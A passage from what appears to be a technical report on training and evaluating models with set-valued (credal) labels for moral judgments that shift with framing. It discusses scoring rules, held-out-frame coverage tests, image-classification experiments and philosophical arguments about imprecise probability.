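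Singh and colleagues prove their own version from a definition of honesty for sets. A forecaster whose belief is a set P prefers one report to another only if the first has at least as good an expected score under every member of P. A scoring rule is proper if every forecaster prefers the honest report P to all others in this sense. It is strictly proper if the honest report is also strictly better under at least one member of P.

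Two forecasters show that no strictly proper rule exists. One knows nothing, so her belief is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The other believes the probability is exactly 0.60. For the first to report honestly, the whole interval must score at least as well as 0.60 under every probability, including 0.60. But for the second to report honestly, 0.60 must score strictly better than the whole interval when the probability is 0.60, so no rule can meet both conditions.

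Under their theorem, a merely proper rule must also give every report the same score. The expected score of any fixed report changes in a straight line as the true probability moves from 0 to 1. The line for "0.60" is never better than the line for "anything from 0 to 1", but the two must meet at 0.60, so they coincide. A proper rule can still penalise a report of exactly 0 or 1 that turns out to be wrong. This small exception is missing from the proof, but it does not help with item 1.

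### Drawing the rule at random

Singh and colleagues get around the problem by adding a decision-maker who will act on the forecast. She tells the forecaster how she combines the members of a set, for example by averaging them or by preparing for the worst one, and pays the forecaster a share of what she gains.

If the decision-maker uses a fixed rule, a forecaster can earn as much from another report as from the honest one. In the paper's simulation, the forecaster's honest interval is 0.40 to 0.60. If the decision-maker always uses the midpoint, a report of exactly 0.50 earns as much as that interval. If she prepares for the worst case, other intervals earn as much. The paper proves that this holds for every fixed rule that respects unanimity, meaning that it prefers one action to another whenever that action is better under every probability in the set. The result covers Konek's scores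 for intervals, which mix the worst case and the best case in fixed proportions.

The remedy is to draw the rule after the report. The decision-maker picks a weight w between 0 and 1 at random and uses

(1 − w) × lower bound + w × upper bound

as her probability. The forecaster knows only how she will draw w. Suppose every weight is equally likely, the score is the Brier penalty, and the reported bounds are wrong by e₁ and e₂. The expected extra penalty is then

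(e₁² + e₁e₂ + e₂²) / 3

which is zero only if both bounds are right. Reporting 0.50 in place of 0.40 to 0.60 now costs an extra 0.0033. (The paper's appendix prints the decision-maker's payoff as a squared error, which needs a minus sign.)

This works only if the forecaster also uses the drawn weight to combine their own beliefs. Someone who evaluates every draw at 0.50 still does best by reporting 0.50.

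Framing experiments can avoid that assumption by using the weights as the actual probabilities of showing each frame. For each new judge of item 1, the tester draws w, shows frame A with probability w and frame B otherwise, and applies the Brier penalty to the combined prediction. The chance of a "wrong" answer is then 0.40(1 − w) + 0.70w, so the bounds 0.40 and 0.70 have the lowest expected penalty, and the pooled 0.547 has an expected penalty 0.0075 higher. However, the tester has to know which frames give the lowest and highest shares of "wrong" answers. It would be simpler to score the bounds as two ordinary predictions, the lower against answers in frame B and the upper against answers in frame A.

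### What can count as an outcome

No later event shows whether Karl should have turned the trolley, so the only outcomes available for a moral item are further judgments. These judgments can test a prediction of how people will answer, but not a prediction of whether the act is wrong.

The difference matters most if there is a right verdict and frames distort people's judgments of it. Suppose item 1's act is wrong and a model predicts 1 in every frame. Its average Brier penalty against new judges is 0.453, compared with 0.248 for the pooled probability. The model gets a much worse score even though it is right about the act. Anyone who publishes such scores should therefore describe them as measuring how well a model predicts people's answers.

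The tester can score the model's probability for an "indeterminate" label against how often informed people choose "there is no settled answer". This scores a single distribution in the ordinary way, so the impossibility theorems don't apply.

### A test that holds out whole frames

New judges in the old frames test only whether the original samples were large enough. To find out whether an interval describes framing, the tester needs frames that played no part in building the labels:

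1. Choose the kinds of frame in advance, such as the original wording, the third person and a reversed order, and assign judges to them at random.
2. Leave one kind of frame out of the training labels for every item.
3. Set some items aside as well, so that the model has to predict their intervals from the text.
4. Count how many of the held-out frame's shares fall inside the predicted intervals. This is the coverage.
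5. Report the coverage together with the average width and the average distance by which shares fall outside.
6. Repeat the test with each of the other kinds of frame held out.

Holding out one frame at a time shows how far a label can be trusted, even before any training. For item 1, frame A's share of 0.70 is 0.16 above the range of the other two shares, 0.40 to 0.54. Frame B's share of 0.40 is 0.14 below the range of the other two, 0.54 to 0.70. Only frame C's share falls inside the range of the others. Item 2 is stable, with shares of 0.54, 0.54 and 0.56, and only the 0.56 share falls outside the range of the other two, by 0.02.

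Item 1's result is what one should expect. If a new frame is as likely as any other to be the most extreme, the range of m frames contains its share with probability

(m − 1) / (m + 1)

ignoring ties. That is one in three for two frames and one in two for three. Reaching 90% takes 19 frames. So a label that runs from the lowest to the highest of three shares will miss a fourth frame about half the time, however many judges there are.

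Coverage and width can be combined into one number. For intervals that are meant to contain 90% of frames' shares, the *interval score* is

width + 20 × distance from the interval to the share

where the distance is zero if the share is inside. Apart from a constant factor, this is the sum of the two quantile losses for training a model on the 5th and 95th percentiles. It can reward honesty because it treats the bounds as two separate predictions about how shares vary between frames, and every new frame supplies an observation to check them against.

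A set model also needs baselines for comparison. One is a point model of the same size, trained on pooled probabilities. Another is an interval of constant width around the point model's prediction, which tests whether the set model can identify the unstable items or only captures that some items are unstable. The next table compares invented predictions for items 1 and 2, with all three frames held out.

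| Prediction | Item 1 | Item 2 | Shares covered | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point model | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Constant width of 0.18 | 0.457 to 0.637 | 0.457 to 0.637 | 4 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Constant width of 0.31 | 0.393 to 0.700 | 0.393 to 0.700 | 6 of 6 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Set model | 0.39 to 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.57 | 6 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The point model is bound to lose on coverage, so it should be compared with the set model on a measure that applies to both. The tester can take the midpoint of each predicted interval and compare its cross-entropy on new judgments with the point model's. A tougher version of the constant interval would be wider when the point model's prediction is close to 0.50, because close cases tend to be unstable. A set model that can't beat this version has learned little about framing beyond how evenly people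 are divided.

A good model can score poorly when the sample is small. With 50 judges in the held-out frame, the prediction of 0.53 to 0.57 for item 2 would contain the observed share only about 22% of the time, even if the true share were 0.547 in every frame. With 1,000 judges, it would do so about 80% of the time. The tester can simulate the coverage a perfect model would reach with the same number of judges and compare the model's coverage with that figure instead of 100%.

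### Lists of verdicts and measures of uncertainty

If the model outputs a list of verdicts instead of an interval, testers often score it with *utility-discounted accuracy*. A list that omits the correct verdict scores 0, and a list of n verdicts that includes it starts at 1/n. A utility function then raises the score to reward caution, so a list of two that includes the correct verdict scores 0.65 or 0.80 in the common versions instead of 0.50.

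On yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers {wrong, not wrong} earns 0.65 on every item under the more modest version of the score. If the judges' answers are used as the correct verdicts, the best single verdict for item 2 earns only about 0.55. The score would therefore favour giving both verdicts even though item 2 is perfectly stable across framings, because the score measures how divided people are and not the effect of framing.

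Other measures summarise a credal set without comparing it with anything. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, separate *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness within each distribution, from *epistemic* uncertainty, the extent of the set. For a yes-or-no question with bounds a and b, their formulas are

total = min(1 − a, b)

smallest aleatoric = min(a, 1 − b)

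epistemic = (b − a)/2

and the total equals the smallest aleatoric value plus twice the epistemic one. Item 1's interval of 0.40 to 0.70 gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15. Item 2's interval of 0.54 to 0.56 gives 0.46, 0.44 and 0.01. People disagree about both items, but only item 1 has much epistemic uncertainty.

An older measure, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, works badly for items whose majority reverses. The gap is 0.082 for 0.40 to 0.70, 0.50 to 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.70, because entropy in all three intervals is highest at 0.50 and lowest at 0.70. Half the width differs between them, at 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20 respectively.

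González-García and colleagues compared the measures by *selective prediction*, in which a model declines to answer the cases it is least certain about. With a good measure, accuracy rises quickly as the model declines more cases, and the area under the curve of accuracy against the share declined summarises this. On 59 datasets with at most ten classes, the average area was 86.8% when the model used half the width to choose which cases to decline, and 79.5% when it used the entropy gap. They warn that their measures depend on the extreme members of the set, so one badly calibrated model in an ensemble can distort them; one odd frame could likewise distort an item's interval.

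### The two-headed classifier on images

Wang and Chau ran the most direct experiments on learning from credal labels, using their classifier with a pessimistic and an optimistic head. The main dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 51 people. They trained on the relaxed form of the annotators' shares, which keeps the leading class's share as a lower bound, and tested on 10,000 other photographs, each with one official class.

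The two-headed classifier had an accuracy of 87.0% and a calibration error of 2.9%. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. An ensemble of five networks trained on the annotators' shares as point labels had the same accuracy and a calibration error of 4.3%. The two-headed classifier needs less computation than the ensemble because it is a single network and its second head adds little.

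Other methods were better calibrated. A network that used random dropout when making predictions had a calibration error of 0.9%, though its accuracy was 85.6%. An ensemble trained on majority votes had a calibration error of 1.9% and an accuracy of 85.9%.

Wang and Chau also used two datasets with fewer annotations per image, MiceBone (microscope images of collagen fibres in mouse bone) and TreeVersity (photographs of plants). Their results include something close to a point model of equal size. One rival method, decalibration, starts from an ordinary network trained on point labels, and the paper reports that network's accuracy and calibration before adjustment. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, then calibration error.

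| Dataset | One network, point labels | Five-network ensemble, point labels | Two-headed network, credal labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 84.3%, 1.0% | 87.0%, 4.3% | 87.0%, 2.9% |
| MiceBone | 88.7%, 5.8% | 85.5%, 7.5% | 89.1%, 2.7% |
| TreeVersity | 86.9%, 2.3% | 75.7%, 6.2% | 86.2%, 2.5% |

Compared with the single network, the two-headed classifier was more accurate but less well calibrated on CIFAR-10H, better calibrated on MiceBone, and about equal on TreeVersity. These results are much more mixed than the comparison with the ensemble suggests.

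The ensemble's figures on the two smaller datasets are also hard to believe. Averaging five networks normally raises accuracy a little, but on TreeVersity it seems to have lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 75.7%. Something probably went wrong in training the ensemble, so its results on these datasets are weak evidence for credal labels.

The paper's headline measure, a "balanced quality score", also needs careful interpretation because a method's score depends on which methods it is compared with. The measure rescales accuracy, calibration and selective prediction so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0% and the best gets 100% on each, then averages the three. On CIFAR-10H, the two-headed classifier scored 86.0% against methods trained on point labels and 95.7% against methods trained on majority votes, although its own results were identical in both comparisons.

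### Softened labels

The classifier had its largest advantages with artificial labels. In one set of experiments, Wang and Chau took probabilities for each image from a trained "teacher" network and flattened them before using them as labels. With 100 classes and a ResNet-20 teacher, the two-headed classifier's calibration error was 10.6%, compared with 29.9% for the ensemble. Without the flattening, the errors were 3.9% and 5.9%, and the ordinary single network's error was lower than both, at 2.4%.

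Label smoothing shows a similar pattern. On the ten-class version, raising smoothing from 0.05 to 0.20 left the ensemble's accuracy at 95.2% but increased its calibration error from 5.5% to 18.5%. The two-headed classifier's error rose from 1.5% to 7.6%.

In both cases, the point models probably learned to be underconfident from underconfident labels. The relaxed credal label allows more confident predictions, and the optimistic head makes them. If a label gives the leading class a probability of at least 0.90, the ideal prediction is 0.90 for the pessimistic head and 1 for the optimistic one, so their average is 0.95. Averaging therefore undoes half of the softening, which helps when the labels are too soft, even if the model has learned nothing about which labels are imprecise.

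### Separating the label from the network

The two-headed classifier differs from the baselines in both its labels and its architecture. Wang and Chau's appendices include baselines trained on majority votes, significance tests and other measures of uncertainty, but no experiment trains the same two-headed network on point labels. A suitable control would train one head on the annotators' shares and the other on the majority vote, then average their outputs. This control uses no sets, and its ideal average in the example above is also 0.95. If it did as well as the credal version, the credal labels would not explain any advantage over the baselines.

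A study of ordinary soft labels shows how to separate such effects. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out that collecting more annotations shows how divided people are and also corrects some wrong image labels. Earlier studies credited both effects to soft labels.

Pavlovic and colleagues asked 480 people to label handwritten digits, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, with about six people per image. They then trained the same networks on the original labels, the new majority votes and the new soft labels. The top digit is the same in the majority votes and the soft labels, so any difference between their results comes from the spread of the answers. On images that divided the annotators, soft labels changed accuracy by −0.9 to +4.9 percentage points compared with majority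 votes, depending on the network and on how "unsure" answers were counted. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that the larger benefits are better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results between training runs.

The equivalent test for sets would keep the network and every label's midpoint fixed and change only the widths. One version of the dataset would have the true widths, and the other would have the same widths shuffled at random among the items. If training on the shuffled widths gives equally good predictions for held-out frames, the model hasn't learned anything from the true widths.

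Pavlovic and colleagues also argue that calibration error is unsuitable when people disagree, because it depends only on the most probable class. They use the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution instead. The same criticism applies to the image experiments with two heads, which score predictions against one official class. A photograph of a cat has a right answer even if some annotators see a dog, so these experiments mainly test whether credal labels help a model find that answer.

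### Checking whether the set contains people's answers

Wang and Chau don't report how often the predicted segment contains the annotators' distribution. They explain that measuring this coverage would need a separate analysis, and that success in selective prediction doesn't show that the segment recovers the true credal set. A wide segment may therefore be a good sign of likely error even if it poorly estimates where people's answers lie.

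Javanmardi and colleagues do test the coverage of their conformal credal sets. They use ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which many annotators judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Some pairs are nearly unanimous, with 94% of annotators choosing one answer. Others divide people. When the first sentence was "uh-huh and is it true i mean is it um" and the second was "It is absolutely correct", annotators split 31%, 52% and 17% across the three answers. The predicted sets contained the annotators' distribution with high probability, as the method guarantees.

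This experiment is the closest to the held-out-frame test, but each sentence pair has only one wording, so it holds out items rather than frames. It shows that a set can contain people's answers to a fixed text, which is easier than containing their answers to a reworded one. The training labels were ordinary distributions, and the sets came from the calibration step. A model can therefore make set-valued predictions with a coverage guarantee without being trained on set-valued labels, and anyone who proposes training on sets should show that it does better than calibrating a model trained on ordinary distributions.

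### Subjective and moral tasks

The published gains on subjective tasks are for point labels, as in the experiments by Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, where the task closest to moral judgment was rating politeness. A set label has to outperform the annotators' distribution, which is a stronger baseline than the majority votes those point labels had to beat.

No published study seems to have trained a model on set labels for moral items whose answers change with framing. Wang and Chau used credal labels only for images, and Javanmardi and colleagues trained on ordinary distributions for sentence pairs. Neither study tested whether wider predictions go with larger changes in people's answers when the wording changes.

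## Whether a set represents indeterminacy better than one probability

Items 1 and 2 share a pooled probability of 0.547, so a model trained on that number alone can't learn that framing changes verdicts on item 1 but hardly affects those on item 2. The set is clearly better on this comparison, because the frames' shares range from 0.40 to 0.70 for item 1 and only from 0.54 to 0.56 for item 2.

It is harder to show that a set is better than every single-probability approach, because a label can also give one probability per frame or a probability distribution over the possible shares. Both are precise, and both distinguish the two items.

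### What the pooled number leaves out

Philosophers illustrate the same complaint with coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a coin known to be fair with one of unknown bias. Both seem to deserve a probability of 0.5 for heads, but only the fair coin's number is supported by evidence. The philosopher James Joyce argues that this difference is worth representing because people may reasonably prefer to bet on the fair coin. A set of probabilities represents the difference by assigning heads 0.5 for the fair coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the other.

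The unknown coin is only partly comparable to the moral items. Its interval is wide because nobody has tossed it. Item 1 has 150 judgments, as many as item 2, and item 1's interval is wide because those judgments differ between frames. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about two reliable witnesses who contradict each other. The width of an interval is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence there is.

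A model can learn something about disagreement from point labels. When Singh, Tiwari and colleagues trained models on annotators' distributions instead of majority votes, the models became more uncertain on the inputs that annotators disagreed about. The correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the annotators' answers rose from 0.13 to 0.28 for pairs of sentences and from 0.35 to 0.49 for images. But items 1 and 2 have the same pooled entropy, 0.689, so a model could match it exactly on both and still fail to distinguish them.

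A newer method for language models has the same limit. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a verdict, a written rationale and a confidence score when judging texts for sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language. Part of the reward is 1 minus the gap between the model's confidence and the share of annotators who gave that verdict. For both of our items, the answer that earns the full reward is "wrong" with a confidence of 0.547.

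### Predicting the verdict from the frame

Defenders of single probabilities reply that the coins in the example already differ in how their probabilities respond to new information, so expressing the difference doesn't require a set. A single toss barely changes the probability of heads for a coin that has been tossed a hundred times, but it changes the probability a lot for a coin that has never been tossed.

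This reply works well for moral items. Given that a reader saw frame A, a model's prediction for item 1 should rise from 0.547 to 0.70, while its prediction for item 2 should stay at about 0.54. The label for training a model to do this is a list of three ordinary probabilities, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.54, each attached to its frame.

Anyone with such a list can find the lowest and highest shares, but nobody can tell from "0.40 to 0.70" which frame produced each number. This matters when the mix of frames is known. If 80% of readers see frame A (0.70) and 20% see frame B (0.40), the list gives a probability of 0.64, while the interval only places it somewhere between 0.40 and 0.70.

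Separate intervals also lose the connections between items. Suppose another act has the reverse pattern, with 40% calling it wrong in frame A and 70% in frame B. If readers see both acts in the same frame, the average share calling them wrong is 0.55, whether that frame is A or B. Two separate intervals of 0.40 to 0.70 would allow any average in that range. The encyclopedia gives a simpler example, in which separate intervals of 0 to 1 for heads and for tails omit the fact that the two probabilities must add up to 1.

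A list of probabilities by frame is less helpful for a frame that nobody has tested, because the list has no entry for it. The interval is only a rough guide in that case, as the test with held-out frames showed. If the frame is one of the three tested but nobody knows which, the list doesn't give a single prediction, so the user has to choose weights for the frames or accept a range.

### A distribution over the shares

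Putting weights on the shares gives a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over probabilities. With equal weights on 0.70, 0.40 and 0.54, item 1 has a mean of 0.547 and a standard deviation of 0.123. Item 2 has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.009.

A distribution of shares across frames describes the spread better than an interval does. If nine frames give a share of 0.50 and a tenth gives 0.70, the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.70, just as it would if half of the frames gave each share. The distribution shows that only one frame in ten gave 0.70.

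For one reader, however, the distribution collapses to a single number. If μ is the weight on each possible probability p, the chance that the reader says "wrong" is

p* = Σ μ(p) p

which is 0.547 for both items. The encyclopedia concludes that if p* alone guides decisions, the model isn't really imprecise. If the weights guide decisions in some other way, then the model departs from standard probability theory as much as sets do.

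The collapse is less complete when several readers see the same frame. The chance that at least eight of ten such readers say "wrong" is about 16% for item 1 and 10% for item 2, whereas the pooled number alone would give about 10% for both. Anyone estimating how often an item will produce a near-unanimous reaction should therefore keep the distribution.

A distribution over frames needs weights, and equal weights may be wrong because readers outside the experiment may not meet the frames equally often. Joyce uses a coin to illustrate how much a distribution asserts. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and spreads their probability evenly over every possible bias is committed to a chance of exactly 17/101 that a hundred tosses will give fewer than 17 heads. They must therefore think this very slightly more likely than rolling a one with a fair die, which is an oddly exact comparison to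 base on ignorance.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, replies that a person can hold a precise probability while doubting whether it is the rational one to hold. That doubt is an ordinary probability, so no set is needed. This is a reasonable answer to Joyce, but a dataset maker can't work out from it which weights to write down.

| Label | Item 1 | Separates items 1 and 2? | Keeps which frame gave which share? | Needs a mix of frames in advance? |
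|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probability | 0.547 | No | No | Yes |
| One probability per frame | 0.70, 0.40, 0.54 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distribution over shares | Equal weights on 0.70, 0.40 and 0.54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interval | 0.40 to 0.70 | Yes | No | No |

The interval's only advantage over the distribution is that it needs no weights. Its only advantages over the list of probabilities are that it is shorter and doesn't require every item to have the same frames. So the case for sets must depend on what someone does when the weights are missing.

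### A choice with stated costs

Suppose an app must decide how to present the act in item 1 before knowing which of the three frames a reader will see. It can show the act with a warning, show it without one, or pay for a person to review it. How bad each option is depends on whether the reader thinks the act is wrong.

| Option | Reader says "wrong" | Reader says "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 | 0 |
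| Warning | 0 | 10 |
| Human review | 4.8 | 4.8 |

If the probability of "wrong" is p, the expected loss is 10p without a warning and 10(1 − p) with one. The next table gives the expected losses at the two ends of item 1's interval and at the pooled probability.

| Option | p = 0.40 | p = 0.547 | p = 0.70 | Highest cost in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.00 | 5.47 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
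| Warning | 6.00 | 4.53 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Human review | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 |

**Point label.** At 0.547, a warning has the lowest expected cost, so the app warns.

The **worst-case choice** rule selects the option whose highest expected loss across the set is smallest, which here is human review. Philosophers usually state the rule in terms of benefits and call it maximising minimum expected utility.

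**Levi's rule** keeps every option that is best under at least one probability in the set. This is the E-admissibility test from the discussion of candidate verdicts. No warning is best below 0.48, human review is best between 0.48 and 0.52, and a warning is best above 0.52, so the rule keeps all three options.

For item 2, the three rules agree. A warning has an expected loss of at most 4.60 for any probability from 0.54 to 0.56, which is lower than that of either alternative. The interval thus changes the app's behaviour on the unstable item but not on the stable one, while the pooled probability leads to a warning on both.

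Whether the change is an improvement depends on which frames readers see. If they see the three frames equally often, the average loss per reader is 0.27 higher with human review than with a warning. But if 20% see frame A and 80% see frame B, only 46% will say "wrong", and the average loss is 5.40 with a warning, 4.80 with human review and 4.60 with no warning. The worst-case rule leads to a slightly higher loss in the first case but avoids a larger one in cases like the second.

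The two set-based rules can also disagree with each other. If human review cost 5.5, the worst-case rule would still choose it, because 5.5 is less than 6. Levi's rule would reject it, because at every probability either warning or not warning costs 5 or less. So the worst-case rule can choose an option that isn't best under any probability in the set, which many people find strange.

Levi's rule has the opposite weakness, because it often permits more than one option. Singh, Chau and Muandet point out that preferring an option only when it is better under every member of a set gives a partial ordering, so some pairs of options stay unranked until the decision-maker supplies a rule for combining the members. Levi allowed further conditions that depend on the person's values. A designer could, for example, apply the worst-case rule to the options that survive Levi's test. The app would then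 choose human review if review is at 4.8, and a warning if review is at 5.5.

No single frame has a share between 0.48 and 0.52, so human review passes Levi's rule only because the set is convex and therefore includes mixes of frames. Such a mix would arise if a third of readers saw frame A and the rest saw frame B. Someone who knew that all readers would see the same frame should use only the three observed shares, which would rule out human review.

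An app that can detect which frame a reader has does better than any of these rules. It would warn readers of frames A and C but not those of frame B. If the frames are equally common, its average loss would be 3.87, compared with 4.53 for warning everyone. This shows only that the app predicts readers' reactions well. If the act is wrong and frame B makes it look acceptable, the app will omit the warning for exactly the readers whom the frame has misled.

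### The case for leaving frames unweighted

Sometimes there is no correct way to weight the frames. If three frames each bring out a different acceptable way of applying the word "wrong", then giving each a weight of one third implies something about their relative merit that the judgments don't support. Levi made this argument about both individuals and groups. When the members of a committee disagree, averaging their opinions produces another opinion rather than a description of their disagreement.

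The encyclopedia adds that averaging probabilities can destroy points on which they agree. Suppose that two readers of the same frame always answer independently of each other. Both say "wrong" 49% of the time in frame A (0.70 × 0.70) and 16% of the time in frame B (0.40 × 0.40), so an equal mix of the frames gives 32.5%. If the answers were still independent in the mix, the figure would be 30.25%, the square of the pooled share of 0.55, so averaging has lost the independence that held in both frames.

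If a coin toss decides which frame both readers see, this correlation is real and a model should predict it. It is a fault only if the frames are rival standards and nothing picks one at random. Credal labels have the same fault, because a convex set also contains the averages. According to the encyclopedia, Levi's view that credal sets should be convex therefore conflicts with the argument from independence.

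Hard choices provide another argument for using a set. Someone torn between caring for an ailing parent and keeping a job in another city would usually stay torn if the job paid ten pounds more. If the two options were equal in value, the extra ten pounds would make the job the better option. Being torn is therefore different from being indifferent, and a single probability combined with a single scale of value can represent indifference but not being torn.

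Sets reproduce this behaviour. Without the option of human review, the expected loss from not warning minus the expected loss from warning is 20p − 10. Over item 1's interval this ranges from −2 to 4, so Levi's rule allows both options. Reducing the loss from warning by 0.1 changes the range to −1.9 to 4.1, which still allows both. The loss would have to fall by at least 2 for warning to be at least as good under every probability in the interval. With a point label of exactly 0.50, any reduction would make warning the better option.

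I don't think this argument is decisive, though the report's costs make it easy to see why it appeals.

A person with precise probabilities may also be unable to say which option is really better, and they may still not know after ten pounds is added to one option, even if that gives it the higher expected value. So people can stay torn while having precise beliefs, at least if they don't calculate expected values.

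Choices between gambles give firmer evidence that some behaviour fits no single probability. In Daniel Ellsberg's example from 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. A second-order distribution doesn't help, because it averages out to one probability for each colour. The worst-case rule explains both preferences, since the probability of blue could be as low as 0, compared with one third for red, and the probability of "not blue" could be as low as one third, compared with two thirds for "not red".

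Paying 5.5 for human review on item 1 is a choice of the same kind, because no probability of "wrong" would make it the cheapest option. Critics can call both choices mistakes, and the encyclopedia cites experiments in which Ellsberg's pattern was rarer than people usually assume. It also reports Katie Steele's point that the explanation requires beliefs that are really indeterminate. If the set only listed candidates for one correct but unknown probability, one of them would have to justify the choices, and none does.

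### Exact endpoints

Sets face a version of the objection that motivates them. If the evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 0.5, it is hard to see how it could justify an interval of exactly 0.2 to 0.8 and not 0.2 to 0.80001. Carr considers three ways out:

- Several intervals might be equally reasonable. But then several single probabilities might be too, and the argument against precision fails.
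- The interval might always be 0 to 1 unless the objective chances are known. But they almost never are, so nearly every uncertain belief would be the same.
- The boundary might be blurred, with some members counting for more than others. But a weighting of probabilities is a second-order distribution, so the set has become unnecessary.

Carr argues against philosophers who think that vague evidence makes precise beliefs irrational. Her objection has less force against an interval whose bounds are measured. The upper bound for item 1 is 0.70 because 35 of 50 people said "wrong", so nobody has to justify choosing 0.70 over 0.70001.

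The interval depends on earlier, arbitrary choices of frames and method. Other methods give different intervals for the same judgments, and a fourth frame could move either end. A pooled probability also depends on the choice of frames, but less. If 80% of 50 judges said "wrong" in a fourth frame, the pooled probability would rise from 0.547 to 0.61, while the interval would widen by a third.

*Should you go with your best guess?* defends indeterminate beliefs and denies that a distribution over probabilities is always more informative. It argues that there is often no privileged way to choose the distribution, and that declining to choose records that the reasons for any particular guess are insufficient. For item 1, storing the counts by frame also records this, without committing anyone to an interval.

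### Sets that never narrow

Suppose somebody wants the probability that an act is wrong, as opposed to the share of people who call it wrong. New evidence E multiplies the odds of wrongness by a factor L, so a starting probability p becomes

Lp / (1 + (L − 1)p)

If p is 0, the result is 0, and if p is 1, the result is 1, whatever L is. Every value in between also results from some starting value. A set that runs from 0 to 1 therefore still runs from 0 to 1 after any amount of such evidence. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

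In the earlier calculation for Karl's case, the 25 verdicts from one order multiplied the odds by about 38. This changes a set of probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99 into one from 0.28 to 0.9997, but leaves a set from 0 to 1 unchanged.

Joyce accepts this for some cases of complete ignorance. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that it would spread to almost all beliefs. If a set has to include every probability function compatible with the evidence, someone who starts with hardly any evidence has to start with an enormous set. Letting people choose a narrower starting set for themselves would avoid this, but Vallinder points out that it gives up much of the advantage that sets have over precise probabilities, which critics accused of being subjective.

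Others see belief inertia as less of a problem. Walley thought that sets that are nearly, but not completely, uninformative could lead to reasonable conclusions. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) argues that belief inertia doesn't affect a large class of imprecise beliefs.

Another proposal is to discard the starting values that made the evidence very improbable. Suppose we discard any value under which the 25 verdicts were less than a tenth as probable as under the best value. This removes starting values below about 0.076 and leaves Karl's set at 0.76 to 1. The rule works, but someone has to choose the threshold of a tenth.

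Intervals for the share of people who say "wrong" mostly avoid this problem. In Walley's model, the interval can narrow as more people judge the act because the number of imaginary judgments is fixed, which is the kind of choice Vallinder has in mind. If an act has no determinate moral status, a set that never narrows is correct.

Learning something can also make a set wider, which philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each reader of item 1 gets frame A or frame B, and the dataset records the shares 0.40 and 0.70 but not which frame each belongs to. The probability that a reader says "wrong" is exactly 0.55. If somebody then learns that the reader got frame A, but has no idea which frame is stricter, their probability widens to the interval from 0.40 to 0.70. Learning that the reader got frame B would widen it in the same way.

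The philosopher Roger White regards results like this as a sign that something is wrong with imprecise beliefs, because the change is foreseeable and seems to come from irrelevant information. The encyclopedia's reply is that each member of the set is updated sensibly. Someone who thinks frame A is stricter should move to 0.70, someone who thinks the opposite should move to 0.40, and the set contains both opinions. A simpler answer for a dataset is to keep the names of the frames.

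### Turning down a sure gain

The best-known objection to sets comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Somebody offers two bets on a statement H, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person who cares only about money and knows that both bets are coming would never refuse both.

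Let H be the statement that a new person says Karl shouldn't turn the trolley, with an interval of 0.32 to 0.68 because nobody knows the order in which that person will read the stories. As the probability of H rises from 0.32 to 0.68, the expected gain from bet A falls from $7 to −$2, and the expected gain from bet B rises from −$2 to $7. If a bettor applies Levi's rule to each bet separately, both are optional, so the bettor may refuse both and miss the sure $5 from taking them together. With the point label of 0.50, each bet has an expected gain of $2.50, so the bettor accepts both. A bettor using any single probability would accept at least one, because bet A is favourable below 0.60 and bet B is favourable above 0.40.

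Elga then examines rules that might let people use sets without this problem. Betting according to the interval's midpoint avoids it, but the person then acts on one exact number, which was supposed to be unjustified. Another rule requires people to narrow their interval whenever they act, so that refusing bet A raises their probability of H. They would then change their minds about Karl's readers without learning anything about them. A third rule requires people to plan ahead and stick to the plan. Elga objects that if the person cares only about money, bet B has the same consequences whether or not bet A came before it, so having refused bet A can't affect what is rational.

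He later withdrew part of the argument. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that the worst-case rule escapes it, a point that Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, also defend. The person reasons backwards from the second bet:

1. After accepting bet A, they would accept bet B too, because $5 for certain beats a possible expected loss of $2.
2. After refusing bet A, they would refuse bet B too, because refusing is worth $0 and accepting could have an expected loss of $2.
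3. The choice about bet A is therefore between $5 and $0, so they accept it.

Elga notes that the worst-case rule also sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which is hard to defend in a system that should be learning about its users.

Other replies question the demand. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the encyclopedia, they also argue that Elga's reasoning, if valid, would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, holds that the argument fails if imprecise beliefs are a kind of vagueness.

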